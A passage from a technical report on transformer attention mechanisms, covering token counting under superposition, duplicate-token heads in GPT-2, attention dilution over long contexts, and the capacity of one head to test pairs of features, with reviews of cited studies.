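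Their limit for a second task, reporting the count of the most frequent token, doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Suppose each half of the context lists a set of tokens without repeats. The highest count is then 2 if the sets share a token and 1 if they don't. Checking whether two arbitrary sets share a token requires a lot of communication between the halves, and in a one-layer transformer all of it must pass through the heads' outputs. The number of heads times their dimensions times the bits per number must therefore be at least of order min(m, n). A layer with 4,096 dimensions in total and 16 bits per number has 65,536 bits, so this bound doesn't exclude a solution for a vocabulary of 32,000.

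### Transformers trained to count

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with d = 16, 32 or 64 dimensions, sequences of n = 50, 100 or 200 tokens, and vocabularies of m = 16 to 512 tokens. They divided the average error by the expected count, n/m, and compared the result with the error from always guessing n/m. The networks did much better than guessing when the vocabulary was small, but this advantage shrank as m grew and disappeared once m was well above d. Networks with more dimensions could handle larger vocabularies. For n = 100 and d = 64, adding layers and heads reduced the error and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

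The paper describes a sharp transition at m = d, but its trained networks deteriorate gradually. Interference would predict a gradual decline. Suppose all tokens are equally common and their directions overlap as little as the Welch bound allows. A token's count then has a variance of about n/m, and after the bias has removed the expected interference, the rest has a variance of about

(n/m) × (m − d)/d

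Guessing the mean and taking the readout at face value give the same squared error at m = 2d, whatever the length of the sequence. For larger m, guessing the mean gives the smaller error. A better readout moves its estimate towards the mean and accounts for a share d/m of the variation in counts, which is one eighth for m = 512 tokens and d = 64 dimensions. This calculation covers only a linear readout of a uniform average, and the trained networks could have used other methods, so the agreement is only suggestive.

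The length test probably failed for reasons other than interference. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32 and tested them on up to 400 tokens. The error rose sharply as soon as the sequences were longer than in training, whereas interference would grow smoothly with n. These networks learned a separate embedding for each position, and training never adjusted those beyond position 50. A network trained only on sequences of 50 could also learn to multiply every share by 50, which would give one eighth of the correct count at n = 400. The problem is not specific to attention. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (Ouellette, Pfister and Jud, 2023) cites earlier work in which recurrent networks, which process one token at a time, also became less accurate beyond the scale of their training data.

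Networks with learned embeddings were bound to fail when the test used 64 tokens instead of 32, because the new tokens' embeddings were untrained. Networks that represented each token by a fixed random vector did generalise to the new tokens. Since random vectors overlap too, this suggests that the failure came from the lack of training rather than from overlap between embeddings.

Yehudai and colleagues also tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Phi 3.5 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model received a list of 5 to 30 numbers and had to count how often one of them occurred, without writing out intermediate steps. The errors of Gemma and Llama rose steeply with the length of the list. Qwen and Phi were much more accurate, though their errors also rose. The researchers attribute this difference to training on code, mathematics and synthetic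 data.

These lists contained only two, four or eight different numbers. Even a single head has room for eight orthogonal directions, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when there are more tokens than dimensions. The models' embeddings of numbers may well overlap, and interference could contribute to the errors, but the theorems don't predict that here. The sample was also small, with ten lists per combination of length and vocabulary. Behrens and colleagues saw similar failures in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely gave the right answer for counts above five in lists of only ten items.

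A different explanation is that counting items one after another takes more steps than a network has layers. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) make this argument in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* and show that writing out intermediate steps allows perfect counting under ideal assumptions. In practice, Gemma's errors still rose with list length when it could reason step by step. It sometimes lost its place or inserted extra items. In other cases it wrote a short program and made up the output, once reporting 10 when the correct count was 11. Interference within one averaged vector doesn't explain such mistakes.

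### Exact counts with fewer dimensions than tokens

Behrens and colleagues studied a similar task in which the network reports the count of every token in the sequence, so *A B D D B B* becomes 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. In their main experiments, one-layer transformers with 1 to 128 dimensions counted tokens from a vocabulary of 32 in sequences of ten. The researchers distinguish two methods. Inventory-based counting is the histogram method, which uses one neuron per vocabulary token. In relation-based counting, the attention head compares tokens with each other and writes the number of matches along a single direction, so one neuron can read it.

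Ordinary softmax attention needs a special starting token to use the second method. Softmax weights always add up to one, so a direction that all tokens share has the same strength in every average, regardless of the count. With a starting token, the model can read the count from that token's weight, which falls as more tokens match the query.

Both methods can give exact counts with fewer dimensions than tokens, because counts are whole numbers and a small error doesn't make one count look like another. Let M be the largest absolute cosine between two different tokens. In an average of ten tokens, the readout, measured in occurrences, is at most 1 + 9M for a token that occurs once and at least 2 − 8M for one that occurs twice. These ranges don't overlap if M < 1/17. For a sequence of n tokens, the condition is M < 1/(2n − 3).

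According to the Welch bound, 32 tokens in sequences of ten need at least 29 dimensions, only three fewer than one dimension per token. Behrens and colleagues could not find a set of 32 vectors that reaches this limit. The possible reduction shrinks as sequences get longer. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and sequences of 512 tokens, the same bound gives a minimum of about 31,000 dimensions.

Comparing tokens before adding them up makes the requirement much weaker. In attention without a softmax, the weight of each token can be its cosine with the current token. An unwanted token's overlap then enters twice, once in the weight and once in the readout, so its contribution is at most M² instead of M. For ten tokens, M only has to be below 1/3. The Welch bound then allows as few as 8 dimensions (by the paper's formula, though its text gives 7), and Behrens and colleagues built a working network with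 12. A softmax can suppress non-matching tokens even more strongly, so the number of dimensions only has to grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. However, longer sequences then require more extreme scores and more precise arithmetic.

Trained networks also found nearly perfect solutions with fewer than 32 dimensions. When the dimension was too small, networks with attention but no softmax tended to overcount occurrences. Learned embeddings worked better than fixed random ones, especially in networks with a softmax and a starting token.

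Accuracy was only slightly lower for sequences of 15 tokens than for 10, but much lower for 30, even in settings where exact solutions exist. Behrens and colleagues suspect that training becomes harder with so many possible inputs, since they didn't increase the amount of training. A decline in accuracy with length therefore doesn't show that interference is the cause.

### How language models use distant context

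Attention weights in a language model are neither fully uniform nor fixed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention*, measured what heads in Pythia-2.8B collect from different distances. They divided the context before each position into groups of 64 tokens and summed the attention-weighted value vectors in each group. They then counted how many directions were needed to account for 90% of the variation across 24,000 of these sums for each head and distance. This number generally fell with distance.

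Averaging could produce this pattern. Suppose a text's topic contributes one tenth as much variance to a single value vector as differences between individual tokens do. An even average of 64 independent tokens divides the token variance by 64 but leaves the topic variance unchanged, so the topic now contributes 6.4 times as much variance as the tokens. If the topic varies along only a few directions, most of the average's variance will lie along those directions too. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they caution that their measurement describes the weighted sums rather than the keys and values themselves.

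They tested whether models need all the dimensions for distant tokens. In a 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch, they reduced the vectors of tokens outside the most recent 128 positions from 512 dimensions to 128 before the attention heads read them. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, averaged 99.7% of the unchanged model's over three training runs, a difference within the variation between runs. Reducing the vectors of all tokens raised perplexity to 103.8% of the unchanged model's.

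Good predictions don't require a model to retain every distant word, so this result alone doesn't show that individual tokens remain readable. A test on a version of Llama 3 8B that stores compressed vectors is more informative. Wang and colleagues cut these vectors from 512 to 256 dimensions for all but the latest 256 tokens. On RULER, a long-context benchmark run with 8,192 tokens, the model kept 97.8% of its original score. Its heads could still put most of their weight on a few relevant tokens, which keeps the number of items in the sum far below the context length.

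## Attention heads in GPT-2 that compare tokens before averaging

A head with uniform attention adds up all the tokens, and later layers test the sum. A head can instead compare its query with each key before averaging and give most of the weight to the tokens that match. The other tokens then contribute little to the average, so they cause little interference.

### The lead that a match needs

Suppose that one key scores T higher than each of n others. The match then gets a softmax weight of

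e^T / (e^T + n)

and every other token gets 1/(e^T + n). The match has half of the weight when T = ln n and 90% of it when T = ln(9n).

| Other tokens (n) | Weight of the match at T = 5 | T for half of the weight | T for 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 11.5 | 13.7 |

Each tenfold increase in context length raises the necessary lead by only 2.3.

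Identifying the matching token from the head's output requires a smaller lead in attention score than giving that token most of the weight. With a lead of T, the match gets e^T times the weight of any other token, so the noise relative to its signal falls from √(n/d_head) to e^(−T) √(n/d_head). With 4,096 other tokens, 128 dimensions and a lead of 5, the match gets only 3.5% of the weight, but the noise falls from 5.7 to 0.04 times the signal. A later layer could identify the token if a bias removes what the other tokens have in common and the weak signal stands out from the rest of the residual stream.

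The scores are also noisy, because they are inner products in d_head dimensions. If the directions are random, the largest of n accidental cosines is at most about √(2 ln n/d_head). For 1,000 tokens and 64 dimensions, it is typically about 0.4, compared with 1 for an exact match. This maximum grows only as √(ln n), while the noise in a uniform average grows as √n. An overlap that all tokens share narrows the exact match's lead but doesn't favor any wrong token, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

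### Finding a signal that an average would lose

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, calculate how much weaker a signal can be and still be detected if a head compares tokens before averaging them. In their model, a sequence has n tokens, each a vector of Gaussian noise. Some sequences contain a signal, a fixed vector of length θ added to R tokens at unpredictable positions. The classifier has to decide whether the signal is present.

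For a linear classifier applied to the plain average, the signal is Rθ/n and the noise is 1/√n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is Rθ/√n. If the number of signal tokens R is fixed, θ has to grow faster than √n for the error to vanish. The same is true of a linear classifier with separate weights for each position, because the signal tokens can be at any position.

With softmax attention, θ only has to exceed √(2 ln n) by a constant factor. Each token's noise along the signal direction is a standard normal variable, and the largest of n such values is about √(2 ln n). A token whose signal exceeds this value gets the highest score, and a sharp softmax gives it nearly all the weight.

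For n = 10,000, √n is 100 and √(2 ln n) is 4.3. These thresholds apply in the limit of very long sequences. At finite lengths, some errors still occur when the signal is just above the threshold. With 10,000 tokens, one signal token and θ = 8, a classifier that uses only the highest score can keep its error rate below 1%. If half of the sequences contain the signal, a classifier that uses the average is wrong 48% of the time, barely better than guessing.

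The calculation also applies to random token directions. A matching token's readout is √d_head times as large as the typical readout of any other token, so √d_head takes the place of θ. Averaging over n tokens therefore gives the same signal-to-noise ratio as before, √(d_head/n), while comparing them separately requires d_head to exceed 2 ln n. With 64 dimensions, averaging works only for far fewer than 64 tokens, but separate comparison could in principle search trillions.

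Barnfield and colleagues prove that the softmax is essential in their model. They replace it with an activation function that turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. About half of the noise tokens have positive scores, so each of these keeps at least the weight the function assigns to a score of zero. Their total contribution grows with n, so θ again has to grow faster than √n. The proof assumes the function stays the same at every length, so it doesn't rule out a function whose cutoff rises with n.

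A network can also learn the comparison quickly. When the weights start at zero, the first training step leaves attention uniform but weakly aligns the output weights with the signal. In the second step, this alignment starts to turn the query vector towards the signal. With enough training examples, the cosine between the query and the signal approaches 1 in magnitude. In some settings the cosine is negative, so the head gives less attention to the tokens it should select. Barnfield and colleagues confirmed the predicted alignment in simulations with 1,000 dimensions but only ten tokens per sequence.

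### Heads that respond to repeated tokens

The simplest comparison tests whether the current token has occurred before. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified heads in GPT-2 small that do this, which they called duplicate-token heads, while studying how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has to detect that *John* occurs twice in order to predict *Mary*.

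*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) measures this behavior directly by feeding a model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy, then averaging the attention from each token in the copy to its counterpart in the original. Using random sequences rules out matches that depend on meaning, and the distance between the copies distinguishes duplicate-token heads from heads that always attend to the previous position.

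In the preprint *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) examined such heads more closely. He wrote 100 sets of three sentences. The first sentence in each set repeats a content word, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". The second repeats none, and the third is the first with the second *doctor* replaced by a synonym, *physician*. He then measured the attention of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, each of which has 64 dimensions.

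Four heads stood out. L0H5 is head 5 in layer 0, counting from zero. The ratio compares how much a repeated word attends to its first occurrence with how much a non-repeated word attends to a random earlier position.

| Head | Attention to the first occurrence | Ratio | Attention to a synonym, relative to an exact repeat | Ratio on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 146 | 8% | 49 |
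| L0H5 | 0.452 | 74 | 1% | 54 |
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 53 | 29% | 23 |
| L3H0 | 0.277 | 51 | 25% | 15 |

The next-highest ratio among the other 140 heads was only 2.7, and an untrained model had no such heads. The first three heads missed none of the 238 repeated tokens, and L3H0 missed one. The ratios are better evidence than these miss counts, because Balogh counted a miss only if the first occurrence received less than 1% of the attention, and even uniform attention would exceed that in a ten-word sentence.

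The Wikipedia check is harder to pass because the passages have up to 256 tokens. Across 761 passages and about 36,000 repeated tokens, the first three heads again missed 0.0%, and L3H0 missed 0.8%. Comparison heads from the same layers had an average ratio of 0.6. Balogh attributes the lower ratios on natural text to common words such as *the*, which repeat often.

We would expect a head that matches identical tokens to put just under half of its attention on the earlier copy of a repeated token. The current position is also part of the context, and its key matches the query too, so a repeated token would split its weight about evenly between itself and the earlier copy. A new token would put most of its weight on itself.

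This also affects what information about the match reaches later layers, because they receive the head's output and not its attention weights. As in the counting tasks, an average of identical value vectors is the same however many copies there are. In GPT-2, the position embeddings give the two copies different vectors, so the head's output could include the earlier copy's position. Balogh measured attention and didn't test how the value vectors carry the result.

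### False positives in contexts of 200 tokens

To test whether the heads fail as the context fills up, Balogh built sequences of 5 to 180 different tokens followed by five new ones. He counted a false positive when a new token gave more than 0.1 of its attention to the earlier ones. In his first version, sequences with more different tokens were also longer. He then repeated the experiment with every sequence padded to 200 tokens.

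| Different tokens | L0H5 | L0H1 | L1H11 | L3H0 and ordinary heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 62.7% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 97.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 0.7% | 4.0% | 100% | 100% |

L0H5 and L0H1 hardly respond to new tokens even with 180 different tokens in the context. All the percentages are multiples of 1/150, which suggests 150 tests per entry. If so, L0H1's false positives rose from two to six, too few to establish a trend.

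After the control, Balogh reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends broadly to the preceding text, because it gives more than 0.1 of its attention to earlier tokens whether or not the current token is new, as the ordinary heads do. It ranks only 50th of 144 heads in his duplicate-token test.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, nevertheless found a component in the weights of L3H0 that detects duplicate names. They split weight matrices into simple components that each read one direction and write another, and traced how these components work together in the task with *Mary* and *John*. Both results can be right, since a head can attend broadly and still contain a component that responds to repeated names.

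### Separate keys explain the results better than a Bloom filter

Balogh interprets the heads as Bloom filters, which store a set in a fixed number of bits and give more false positives as the set grows. His main evidence is head L1H11, whose false-positive rates fit the Bloom filter formula with an R² of 1.0, for a filter of about 5 bits and 0.86 hash functions.

This fit is weak evidence because the formula has two adjustable parameters and three of the five data points are at 100%. That leaves two points to determine the shape of the curve, and many rising curves could pass through both. A real Bloom filter also needs at least one hash function. In the first version of the experiment, the formula fitted L3H0 with an R² of 0.99, but that curve turned out to be an effect of sequence length. Balogh's comparison with other formulas, which favored the Bloom filter, used the same flawed data.

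L1H11's curve could come from the way false positives are counted, which is a simpler explanation than a store that fills up. In a related analysis, Balogh describes the false-positive criterion as the *total* attention to the earlier tokens, which tends to rise with the number of tokens. If each unrelated token gets 1% of the attention, five tokens get 5% and stay below the 10% threshold, while twenty get 20% and exceed it, even if no single token looks like a match. Reporting the largest individual weight along with the total would help distinguish the two explanations.

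The Bloom filter model does not fit L0H5 and L0H1, because a 64-bit filter with one hash function would give 94% false positives after 180 items. Ordinary attention explains these heads' high capacity, though Balogh concludes that the mechanism is still unknown. In each head, GPT-2 keeps a separate 64-number key for every position, so the keys for 180 tokens contain 11,520 numbers, and the query is compared with each key. This memory grows with the context, whereas a Bloom filter's array has a fixed size. If the keys had random directions, the largest of 180 accidental cosines would typically be about 0.34, well below the 1 of an exact match.

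With separate keys, false positives should come from tokens that resemble the current one, not from the number of tokens stored. Balogh's similarity experiment supports this. He replaced the second occurrence of each of 100 words with words of varying cosine similarity to the original in GPT-2's embedding space. For *chapter*, the replacements included *sections* (0.9), *trilogy* (0.5) and *sulfur* (0.1).

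| Head | Attention at cosine 0.9, relative to an exact repeat | False positives at cosine 0.9 | False positives at lower cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | 17% | 37% | 0% by 0.5 |
| L0H1 | 44% | 58% | 0% by 0.4 |
| L1H11 | 50% | 85% | 17% at 0.5, 1% at 0.4 |

Attention falls much faster than similarity, as expected from the exponential in the softmax. Balogh compares the heads to "distance-sensitive" Bloom filters, which test whether an item is close to a stored one. The comparison describes the errors well, but any head that compares queries with keys by inner products is likely to make similar errors, whether or not it has a shared store. Balogh acknowledges that his evidence is behavioral and that he didn't analyse the query and key weights.

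### What the heads contribute

Balogh also replaced the four heads' outputs with an average output. Perplexity rose by 9.3% on sentences with repeated content words and by 13.0% on sentences without them, so the heads do more than help with repetition. If a new token attends mainly to itself, the head returns information about that token, and replacing the output removes that information. The sentences without repeated content words also contained other repeated words, such as *the*.

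Setting the outputs to zero instead gave a rise of 14.3% with repeats and practically no change without them. Balogh prefers the first method because zero can be far from any output the head normally produces. With that method, L3H0 had almost no effect by itself, as expected of a head that doesn't select particular tokens.

Balogh didn't discover these heads. His three remaining ones rank first, second and fourth in GPT-2 small by their response to duplicate tokens. He argues that they are more general than other duplicate-token heads, because they respond 2.8 times as strongly to repeated words that aren't names. But he selected them for their response to repeated content words, so some advantage of this kind was likely.

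He found similar heads in three other models: 3 of 384 heads in GPT-2 medium, 27 of 720 in GPT-2 large and 4 of 144 in Pythia-160M, nearly all in early layers. He describes the fixed-length test only for GPT-2 small, where it eliminated one of four candidates, so the counts for the other models may be too high. None of these models has more than about 700 million parameters.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, reading prose. Keys that follow an earlier copy of the last two tokens get more than twice as much attention as keys that follow a copy of only the last one, and keys that follow a three-token match get even more. Attention to the matching tokens shows the same pattern. This suggests that heads in larger models also compare tokens, and that they use earlier tokens as well as the current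 one.

Heads in other models compare tokens to copy text. *DySCO* (2026) describes "retrieval heads", usually fewer than 5% of a model's heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the token that the model is about to write. Their query has to represent the next token, which takes more prior computation than matching the current token with itself.

### How long a context a head can search

If the scores have an upper limit, so does the length of context in which a single token can dominate. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, give a short proof. Suppose that the vectors have length at most one and the query and key matrices can produce scores only between −σ and σ. The largest possible lead is then 2σ, and in a context of n tokens no token can have a weight above

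e^(2σ) / (e^(2σ) + n − 1)

For σ = 5, the best match can have half of the weight among about 22,000 tokens, but only 2% among a million. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to other ways of turning scores into weights. If the scores are bounded and the function that converts them is smooth, positive and independent of n, every weight lies between two constants divided by n.

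These proofs bound the attention weights but not what the model can compute from them. Liu and colleagues point out that the value matrix can remove irrelevant tokens if they lie in directions of their own. The average then contains only relevant tokens, and a later normalisation can restore its size. Dilution remains a problem if the number of relevant tokens also grows.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a simple memory task in which a sequence contains instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read the last bit written. The models made occasional errors on sequences with unusually many or unusually few instructions to ignore, whereas a small recurrent network made none in 100 training runs. Penalizing spread-out attention during training cut the transformers' errors by about a factor of ten but never to zero. In some models trained with this penalty, a head concentrated on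 the wrong position, so a high attention weight on a position doesn't guarantee that the head has selected the right one. Training on more of the rare sequences reduced errors far more than any other change.

Mudarisov and colleagues also measured how many tokens a head can separate from the rest. They ran GPT-2 on chapters of *War and Peace* and computed the weighted sum of the N tokens with the largest attention weights. They then compared the distances between this sum and the remaining tokens with the distances expected for a random selection. Once N reached about 6% of the context, or roughly 60 of 1,024 tokens, a statistical test could no longer distinguish the two sets of distances.

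In a second test, a selected token counted as distinguishable if its weighted vector was closer to the sum than the weighted vector of any token outside the selection. The share of distinguishable tokens fell as N rose to about 16 and then stayed between 70% and 85%. Neither test measures whether an inner product could detect a token in the sum. A token can be far from the sum and still have a clear readout, so these percentages don't measure a head's capacity.

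Higher scores can make training unstable. When two tokens have nearly the same score, a small change can move most of the weight from one to the other. Mudarisov and colleagues show that this sensitivity grows in proportion to the sharpness of the softmax.

### Making attention sharper as the context grows

One remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with ln n. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a version, Scalable Softmax, in which each head also learns its own constant. Suppose a match leads 100 other tokens by 5, which gives it 60% of the weight. With 100,000 other tokens, ln n is 2.5 times as large, so the lead rises to 12.5 and the match gets 73% of the weight, compared with 0.15% without the scaling. This works only if the original lead was larger than ln n. If it was smaller, the match still loses weight as the context grows, though more slowly.

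An experiment in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) supports scaling attention scores with length. The model had to find a planted statement in a long text. Without scaling, it did poorly on texts longer than those in training. Multiplying all scores by 1.5 helped somewhat, and a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position worked best.

The factor ln n is exactly right when all competitors trail the match by the same amount, but real scores are uneven. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, derive the necessary sharpness from how many tokens score close to the highest. For each gap t, they take the logarithm of the number of tokens within t of the highest score, including the top token, and divide it by t. The largest of these ratios gives the scale of the factor by which to multiply the scores.

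For example, suppose 10 tokens are within 1 of the highest score and 10,000 are within 5. The two results are ln(10)/1 = 2.3 and ln(10,000)/5 = 1.8, so the few close competitors matter more than the thousands of distant ones. The necessary factor has to rise if a longer context adds close competitors, but it may hardly change if the context adds only distant tokens.

Hayase and Karakida tested powers of ln n in two models. When they ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training context of 8,192 tokens, it predicted best with a power of 2 to 2.5 rather than its default of 1. They also trained a small GPT model that could learn a separate sharpness for each position, and a power of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted best. The experiments measure different things, but neither supports ln n as a universal rule.

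For keys spread at random over a sphere, Bruno and colleagues find that the sharpness needed grows as n^(2/(d − 1)), because a longer context contains more keys that lie close to the query. In 64 dimensions, going from a thousand tokens to a million raises the sharpness needed by only 25%, whereas ln n doubles. In three dimensions, the sharpness needed grows in proportion to n. Heads that compare tokens along only a few directions may therefore need much more sharpening than others.

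*AdaRoPE* (2026) also argues against using the same factor for every head. Sharper attention helps a head find one earlier token, but it could make a head worse at estimating a text's topic or language, which requires averaging over many tokens.

Sharpening can also fail to compensate when the score difference between the top keys and the rest shrinks. *SharpDraft* (2026) therefore separates changes in this difference from the effect of having more keys. Its scaling rule keeps the total weight of the top keys constant under stated assumptions. The paper applies the rule to speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens for a larger model to check. The larger model accepts fewer of these proposals as the text grows longer.

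A model can also reduce the number of tokens that compete. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very large document collections to diluted attention. Besides sharper scores, it discusses scoring whole documents first and passing only a shortlist to the softmax. Cutting 100,000 tokens to 1,000 lowers the score lead a match needs for half of the attention weight from 11.5 to 6.9. But if the shortlist leaves out the right document, sharpening the scores can't recover it.

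## One attention score that tests many pairs of features

A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier copy of the current token. Other heads have to connect different features. For instance, at the word *is*, a head may need to attend to an earlier *it* or *there*. Suppose a head should attend to an earlier position if the current position has feature i and the earlier one has feature j, for any of B pairs (i, j). Both positions hold several features in superposition, and the head has to test all B pairs with a single attention score per earlier position.

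### A sum of products

Let x be the residual stream at the current position and y the residual stream at an earlier one. The query is a matrix times x and the key is a matrix times y, so the score equals xᵀWy, where W is a d × d matrix that combines the two.

To test a single pair, W can be the outer product u_i u_jᵀ. The score is then (u_i · x)(u_j · y), the product of two ordinary readouts. It is close to 1 if both features are present with strength 1 and close to 0 if either is absent. To test a list, the head adds up the outer products:

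W = Σ u_i u_jᵀ  and  score = Σ (u_i · x)(u_j · y)

where both sums run over the listed pairs.

Take three pairs, *cat*–*mouse*, *red*–*wine* and *Paris*–*France*. The current position holds *cat* and *red*, with the same overlapping directions as in the first example of this report, so its readouts for *cat*, *red* and *Paris* are 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1. The readouts at the earlier positions are invented:

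| Earlier position | Readouts of *mouse*, *wine*, *France* | Products for the three pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mouse* + *night* | 1.1, −0.1, 0.2 | 1.21, −0.11, 0.02 | 1.12 |
| *France* + *night* | −0.1, 0.1, 1.1 | −0.11, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.11 |
| *king* + *night* | 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.11, −0.22, 0.01 | −0.10 |

Only the first position completes a pair, and it gets by far the highest score. A pair with neither feature present adds very little, because its error is the product of two small numbers. A half-match, where only one of the two features is present, adds a larger error.

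In a long list, nearly all pairs have neither feature present. If each position holds k features, both readouts of such a pair have a typical error of √(k/d), so their product is about k/d. With random directions the B errors have random signs, and they add up to a noise of about

k√B/d

With d = 4,096, k = 4 and 10,000 pairs, the noise is 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. The noise would match the signal only at about a million pairs.

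### The limit set by the head's dimensions

The query and key have only d_head dimensions, so the rank of W cannot exceed d_head. Each outer product normally adds one to the rank, so the naive construction can store only d_head pairs, which is 64 or 128 in a typical head.

A longer list fits if the head accepts more noise:

1. The key matrix projects y onto a random subspace with d_head dimensions.
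2. The query matrix sends each listed direction u_i to the projection of its partner u_j. If x contains several listed features, the query is the sum of their partners' projections.
3. Projection shrinks the squared length of u_j to about d_head/d, so the head multiplies the score by d/d_head. A matching pair then contributes about 1 again.

The rescaling also enlarges the errors. The readout at the earlier position now has an error of √(k/d_head) instead of √(k/d), and the noise from the whole list becomes

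k√(B/(d × d_head))

It stays below the signal as long as B is smaller than d × d_head/k². For a fixed small k, a head can therefore check on the order of d × d_head pairs. With d = 4,096 and k = 4, the noise grows as follows:

| Pairs in the list (B) | Noise if W could have full rank | Noise with d_head = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.31 | 1.7 |

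At 128 pairs the head doesn't need the projection and can have the lower noise.

No construction can store arbitrary lists of many more than d × d_head pairs, which is half the number of weights in the head's query and key matrices. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, proves this for positions that hold one item each. His simplest proof assumes that each weight has a fixed number of bits. The weights then have a limited number of possible settings, and each possible list needs its own setting. To store any list of B pairs among m items, the total key dimension across all heads must therefore be at least of order (B/d) log(m²/B). He also proves the bound for weights of unlimited precision, provided that their size is bounded and the scores of listed and unlisted pairs differ by a fixed margin.

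The list of pairs can be much longer if it has some structure. The single outer product (u_1 + u_2)(u_3 + u_4)ᵀ tests four pairs, matching each of the first two features with each of the last two. With d_head such blocks, each with about d/√d_head features per side, the list has about d² pairs, or 17 million at d = 4,096. If a single rotation maps every u_i to its partner, the head can store an approximation of the rotation instead of the list, and the noise is about k/√d_head however many pairs there are. Matching identical features is the special case in which the rotation is the identity, so a duplicate-token head doesn't need a separate entry for every word.

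### What "about d × d_head" leaves out

The estimate ignores constant and logarithmic factors, which matter at realistic sizes. With exactly d × d_head pairs, the noise is as large as the signal even if each position holds only one feature. A head that searches a long context can test far fewer pairs, because the match has to score higher than the largest error across many positions.

Half-matches also add error. If the current position has feature i, every earlier position without i's partner j is a half-match, with an error of about √(k/d_head). For k = 4 and d_head = 128, that is 0.18, and shortening the list doesn't reduce it. A feature that belongs to r pairs causes r such errors at once, so no feature can belong to more than about d_head pairs.

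The following success rates are calculated for random directions and a random projection. They assume 1,000 competing positions, one listed feature at the current position and no feature in more than one pair. Success means the matching position gets the highest score.

| Head | Features per position | Pairs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4,096, d_head = 128 | 1 | 10,000 | 99% |
| d = 4,096, d_head = 128 | 4 | 1,000 | 75% |
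| d = 768, d_head = 64 | 4 | 200 | 35% |
| d = 768, d_head = 64, no projection | 4 | 64 | nearly 100% |

In a head the size of those in GPT-2 small, tripling the list beyond the naive limit would therefore make the search unreliable, even though d × d_head is about 49,000. A better approximation of W than a random projection would reduce the noise, probably by a constant factor, and training may find even better arrangements. The formula describes how capacity grows with size, but it is a poor guide to the number of pairs in a particular head.

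The required accuracy also depends on how the head uses the score. If the head only has to attend to the best position, a score of 0.8 for a match is fine as long as every other score is clearly lower. If two matching positions should share the attention, their scores have to be nearly equal. When scores are multiplied by 20 before the softmax, a match at 1.0 gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of a match at 0.9.

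*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for linear attention, which stores keys and values in a sum of outer products. The number of items a layer can store is limited to a multiple of the key dimension if it must reconstruct values accurately, but the limit rises to the square of that dimension, up to a logarithmic factor, if it only has to pick the right value from a known set. The full-rank noise formula gives the same quadratic scaling, since √B/d reaches 1 at B = d².

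All these estimates are for typical combinations of features. Covering every possible combination would require far more dimensions, as in the quadratic bound of Garg and colleagues.

### Features that exclude each other

Some features don't need nearly orthogonal directions. A position holds exactly one token, so features such as "this is token 1" and "this is token 2" never occur together. If the head only has to find the best match, two dimensions are enough for a vocabulary of any size, at least with unlimited precision. The m tokens can be spaced equally around a circle, with each token's query and key at the same point. The inner product is then largest when the two tokens are identical, even though neighboring tokens have a cosine close to 1.

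The drawback is that an exact match scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. With 100 tokens, the match scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.998, so the head has to multiply its scores by about 4,600 to give the match a lead of 9. With 50,000 tokens, the difference is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both scores to 1. Adding dimensions solves this quickly. Adler shows that if the embeddings are orthogonal and each item has one partner, a single head with on the order of log m dimensions can store all m pairs.

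The circle fails when features occur together. Suppose a position holds two features, at 0 and 90 degrees. Their sum points to 45 degrees and has length 1.41, so an absent feature at 45 degrees has a readout of 1.41, while the two present features each have a readout of 1. As with single readouts, cosines between features must be below about 1/k to rule out such errors for every combination of k features.

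A network could combine both kinds by giving each group of mutually exclusive features its own small subspace. For example, one subspace might encode which token is at a position, and another might encode that token's place in a list. Random directions don't produce this arrangement, so the network would have to learn it during training.

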